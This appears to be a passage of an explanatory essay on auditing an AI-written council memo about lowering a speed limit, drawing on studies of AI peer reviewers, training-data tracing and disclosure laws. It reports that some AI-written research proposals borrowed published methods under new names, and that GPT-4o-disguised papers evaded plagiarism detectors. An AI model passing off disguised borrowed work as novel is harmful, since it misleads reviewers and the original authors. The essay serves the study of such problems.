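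Human reviewers differ from one another more than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals for correctness, significance and evidence. GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised. A panel of humans and models is therefore more likely to notice an unusual assumption than a panel of models alone.

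Dycke and Gurevych examined the step from evidence to conclusion, which depends on a warrant. They used a language model to break that step in different ways in 133 published papers. In one paper, for example, they lowered a reported score from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion drawn from it. They then compared automatic reviews of the damaged papers with reviews of copies that had only harmless changes, such as British spelling.

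None of the 12 reviewing systems responded significantly to the damage. They did not comment more on soundness, write more negative reviews or give lower scores. A simulated reviewer that noticed every flaw did produce a clear difference, so the test could detect one.

These systems used models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and newer models do better on a related test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 73% of the general errors in astrophysics papers and 84% of those in machine-learning papers. General errors included typos as well as contradictions between methods and results. The researchers counted an error as found if the review mentioned it, a lower bar than requiring it to change the overall assessment. Automatic reviewers can therefore now detect some broken logic,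 but these tests do not show whether they would notice an unstated premise that everyone takes for granted.

Zubeldia and colleagues also planted false statements about cited work, such as a reversed conclusion. On the astrophysics papers, their own reviewing system, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors. No other system caught more than 26.7%. On the machine-learning papers this advantage disappeared, apparently because the models had already learned the literature. To check whether a source supports the memo, a reviewer should therefore open the source, especially in a field that the model has learned less well. Even after reading the cited papers, though, the system missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics.

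### Looking for sources on purpose

Reviewers' findings also depend on what they are told to look for. In a 2024 study, experts judged AI-written research proposals more novel than human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written proposals and papers, including some from that study, and told them to presume plagiarism and search for the originals.

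The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) copied or substantially borrowed their method from earlier work, and the original authors confirmed it. Including cases in which the original authors could not be reached, the figure was 36%. The earlier experts had not noticed that one proposal matched a published paper step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix.

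Telling experts to presume plagiarism can lead them to overestimate it. In four cases, the original authors lowered an expert's similarity score by at least two points out of five. The experts also didn't examine any human-written proposals, so the study doesn't show whether people borrow less. It also doesn't establish that a model drew on the matched paper, because the model could have learned the method from a different paper or combined familiar ideas in the same way.

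Software was worse than the experts at finding the originals. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of existing papers, then tested several detectors. Language models recognised the copying about 89% of the time when given both the disguised text and the original, and 51% to 69% of the time when they first had to find the original with an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 cases that the researchers submitted. The hard part of checking a method that the model has renamed, or a paraphrased claim in the memo, is finding the document to compare it with.

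### What outsiders can check

A reviewer needs only the text and a library to write out the memo's warrants and look for supporting studies. Finding matches in the training data requires a searchable copy of that data. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace can work for any model whose provider has the full data, but for a closed model only the provider could run it. Estimating influence also requires the model's parameters and, for some methods, versions of the model saved during training. To test whether several models share an origin, a reviewer would need either their training data or many questions with known answers to measure the errors they share.

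Outsiders can sometimes show that a closed model was trained on a particular text by having it complete a memorised passage, as Waight and colleagues did with state media. Wührl and colleagues point out that this leaves creators to discover and prove that their work was used. Even a successful completion may not identify the source, since the model could have learned the passage from a text that quoted it.

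Two laws require developers to disclose some information about training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Creative Commons explained in July 2026 that the official template requires an account of the main sources, including large public datasets, licensed data and material crawled from the web. Providers may redact some details that they can justify as trade secrets. California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act, or AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets used to develop any generative system they offer to Californians.

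Such summaries show what data a model was trained on, but not which data influenced a particular output. The councillor might learn that the memo's model was trained on a large web crawl and licensed newspapers. If another model's summary listed the same crawl, she would have some reason to suspect that the two models' matching recommendations share an origin. Regulators and researchers could use the summaries to compare models, or to check whether a language or type of publisher seems over-represented.

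She could not tell whether the data included the institute's report, because a summary may name only the larger sources. She could not search for the memo's wording or estimate any document's influence, since both require access to the documents. Even a complete list of websites could mislead her, because text can spread well beyond its original publisher, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media.

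Contracts can go further than these laws. ProRata, a company that runs an AI answer service, has an agreement with an organisation that represents almost all of Denmark's news publishers. The service retrieves their articles to answer questions, and on its website, ProRata promises content partners half the revenue. But Creative Commons notes that ProRata has not published its attribution methods, so outsiders can't judge how accurate they are. In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator required Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately, and to explain its methods to users.

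### A review record for the memo

A reviewer could collect the available evidence in a short record and attach it to the memo. The example below uses invented findings, and its format is not an established standard. Suppose the clerk used a commercial model with unpublished training data and turned off web search. The reviewer looked for studies, then asked models from four other companies to write the same memo.

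| Sentence | Warrant | Match | Support | Influence | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit from 50 to 30 km/h | Unstated; perhaps that a large gain in safety outranks a modest loss of time | Unknown | No local figures on injuries or journey times | Unknown | All four other models agree; common source unknown |
| Research shows that lower speeds reduce deaths and serious injuries | Unstated; that results from elsewhere apply to this town | Unknown | One before-and-after study, read in full; its towns are larger | Unknown | Three other memos also mention unnamed research, perhaps the same studies |
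| Start near schools and extend the limit if the first year goes well | Unstated; that one year can show whether the limit works | Unknown | None found | Unknown | All four other memos propose a trial; common source unknown |

The warrant in the last row is doubtful. Suppose the town averages four serious injuries a year, and the council would count fewer than four as a good first year. If injuries occur independently, the chance of a good year is about 43% even if the new limit changes nothing. If the limit reduces injuries by a quarter, the chance is about 65%. A good first year would therefore multiply the odds that the limit works this well, rather than not at all, by only 1.5. The council could plan a longer trial or measure drivers' speeds instead, and it can decide this without knowing anything about the model's training.

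The influence column is needed even though every entry in it is "unknown". Without it, a reader might assume that the model learned the second sentence from the study in the support column, when the reviewer found that study afterwards.

With an OLMo model, the reviewer could replace "unknown" in the match column with the results of a search, such as "phrase found in many documents; ten read, three support the claim". An influence entry would need more detail, including the behaviour measured, the change to the data, the training process, and whether anyone had checked the estimate by retraining. For the first sentence, it might read: "Estimated effect of removing the institute's report on the probability of '30' relative to '40'; not checked by retraining." The record should also distinguish "unknown" from "searched and found nothing", because only the second is a result.

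If the system had searched the web, the reviewer could remove each fetched passage in turn and ask for the memo again. Creative Commons notes that this can take hundreds of runs for one answer. A method called ContextCite instead removes random sets of sources and uses the results to predict how the answer depends on each one.

The reviewer might also add a line about the clerk's request, since its effect takes little effort to test. If the model recommends 40 km/h in half its memos when the clerk words the request neutrally, the councillor should know that, even though it doesn't fit any of the five columns.

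Gupta and Pruthi's experts, who were told to look for sources, found some that others had missed. An empty cell labelled "warrant" prompts a reviewer in a similar way. We would need a separate test to learn whether this works as well for premises as for borrowed methods, ideally with reviewers who disagree about the policy.

### Costs and misuse

The scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or almost ten minutes on each. At that pace, the memo's 15 entries would take nearly two and a half hours. That much time is reasonable before changing a town's speed limit but not for every email a clerk writes. A model could draft the record much more cheaply, since GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper in Litvak's test. But if the model that wrote the memo also fills in the record, the entries are self-reports. Another model's entries would be more independent,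 though it might miss the same dependencies.

A neat record can also reassure readers more than it should. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings, one thought "very confident" meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. Another thought a percentage showed how accurately the answer reflected its source. Readers could misunderstand "match" or "support" just as easily.

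Some labels can lead readers to mistake similarity for influence. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool with a feature called "Influence Tracing", which turns the user's prompt into an embedding and retrieves the training documents with the most similar embeddings. It does not compare these documents with the answer or estimate their effect on it. For the memo, it would find texts that resemble the clerk's request, but a councillor who saw them labelled "Influence Tracing" would probably think they had shaped the recommendation.

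Detailed records also create privacy problems. Wührl and colleagues imagine a system that logs every source it shows and every suggestion a writer accepts, so that citizens could see how much a model contributed to their town's policy. The same log might reveal a clerk's abandoned drafts, or the name of a resident whose injury prompted the request. The town could publish the completed record and let only an auditor see the full conversation. Excerpts from training documents need similar care, because crawled web pages contain personal information.

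Finally, people will try to influence any record that affects decisions. If the record counts matching documents, a cycling lobby or a motorists' association can publish the same claim on a hundred websites. The reviewer can limit this by judging the evidence behind a claim instead of counting the pages that repeat it. The clerk could also choose the warrant that is easiest to defend and leave out the one that would divide the council. A councillor who opposes the lower limit would be a good person to fill in the warrant column, because she has more reason to look for a premise that others would reject.
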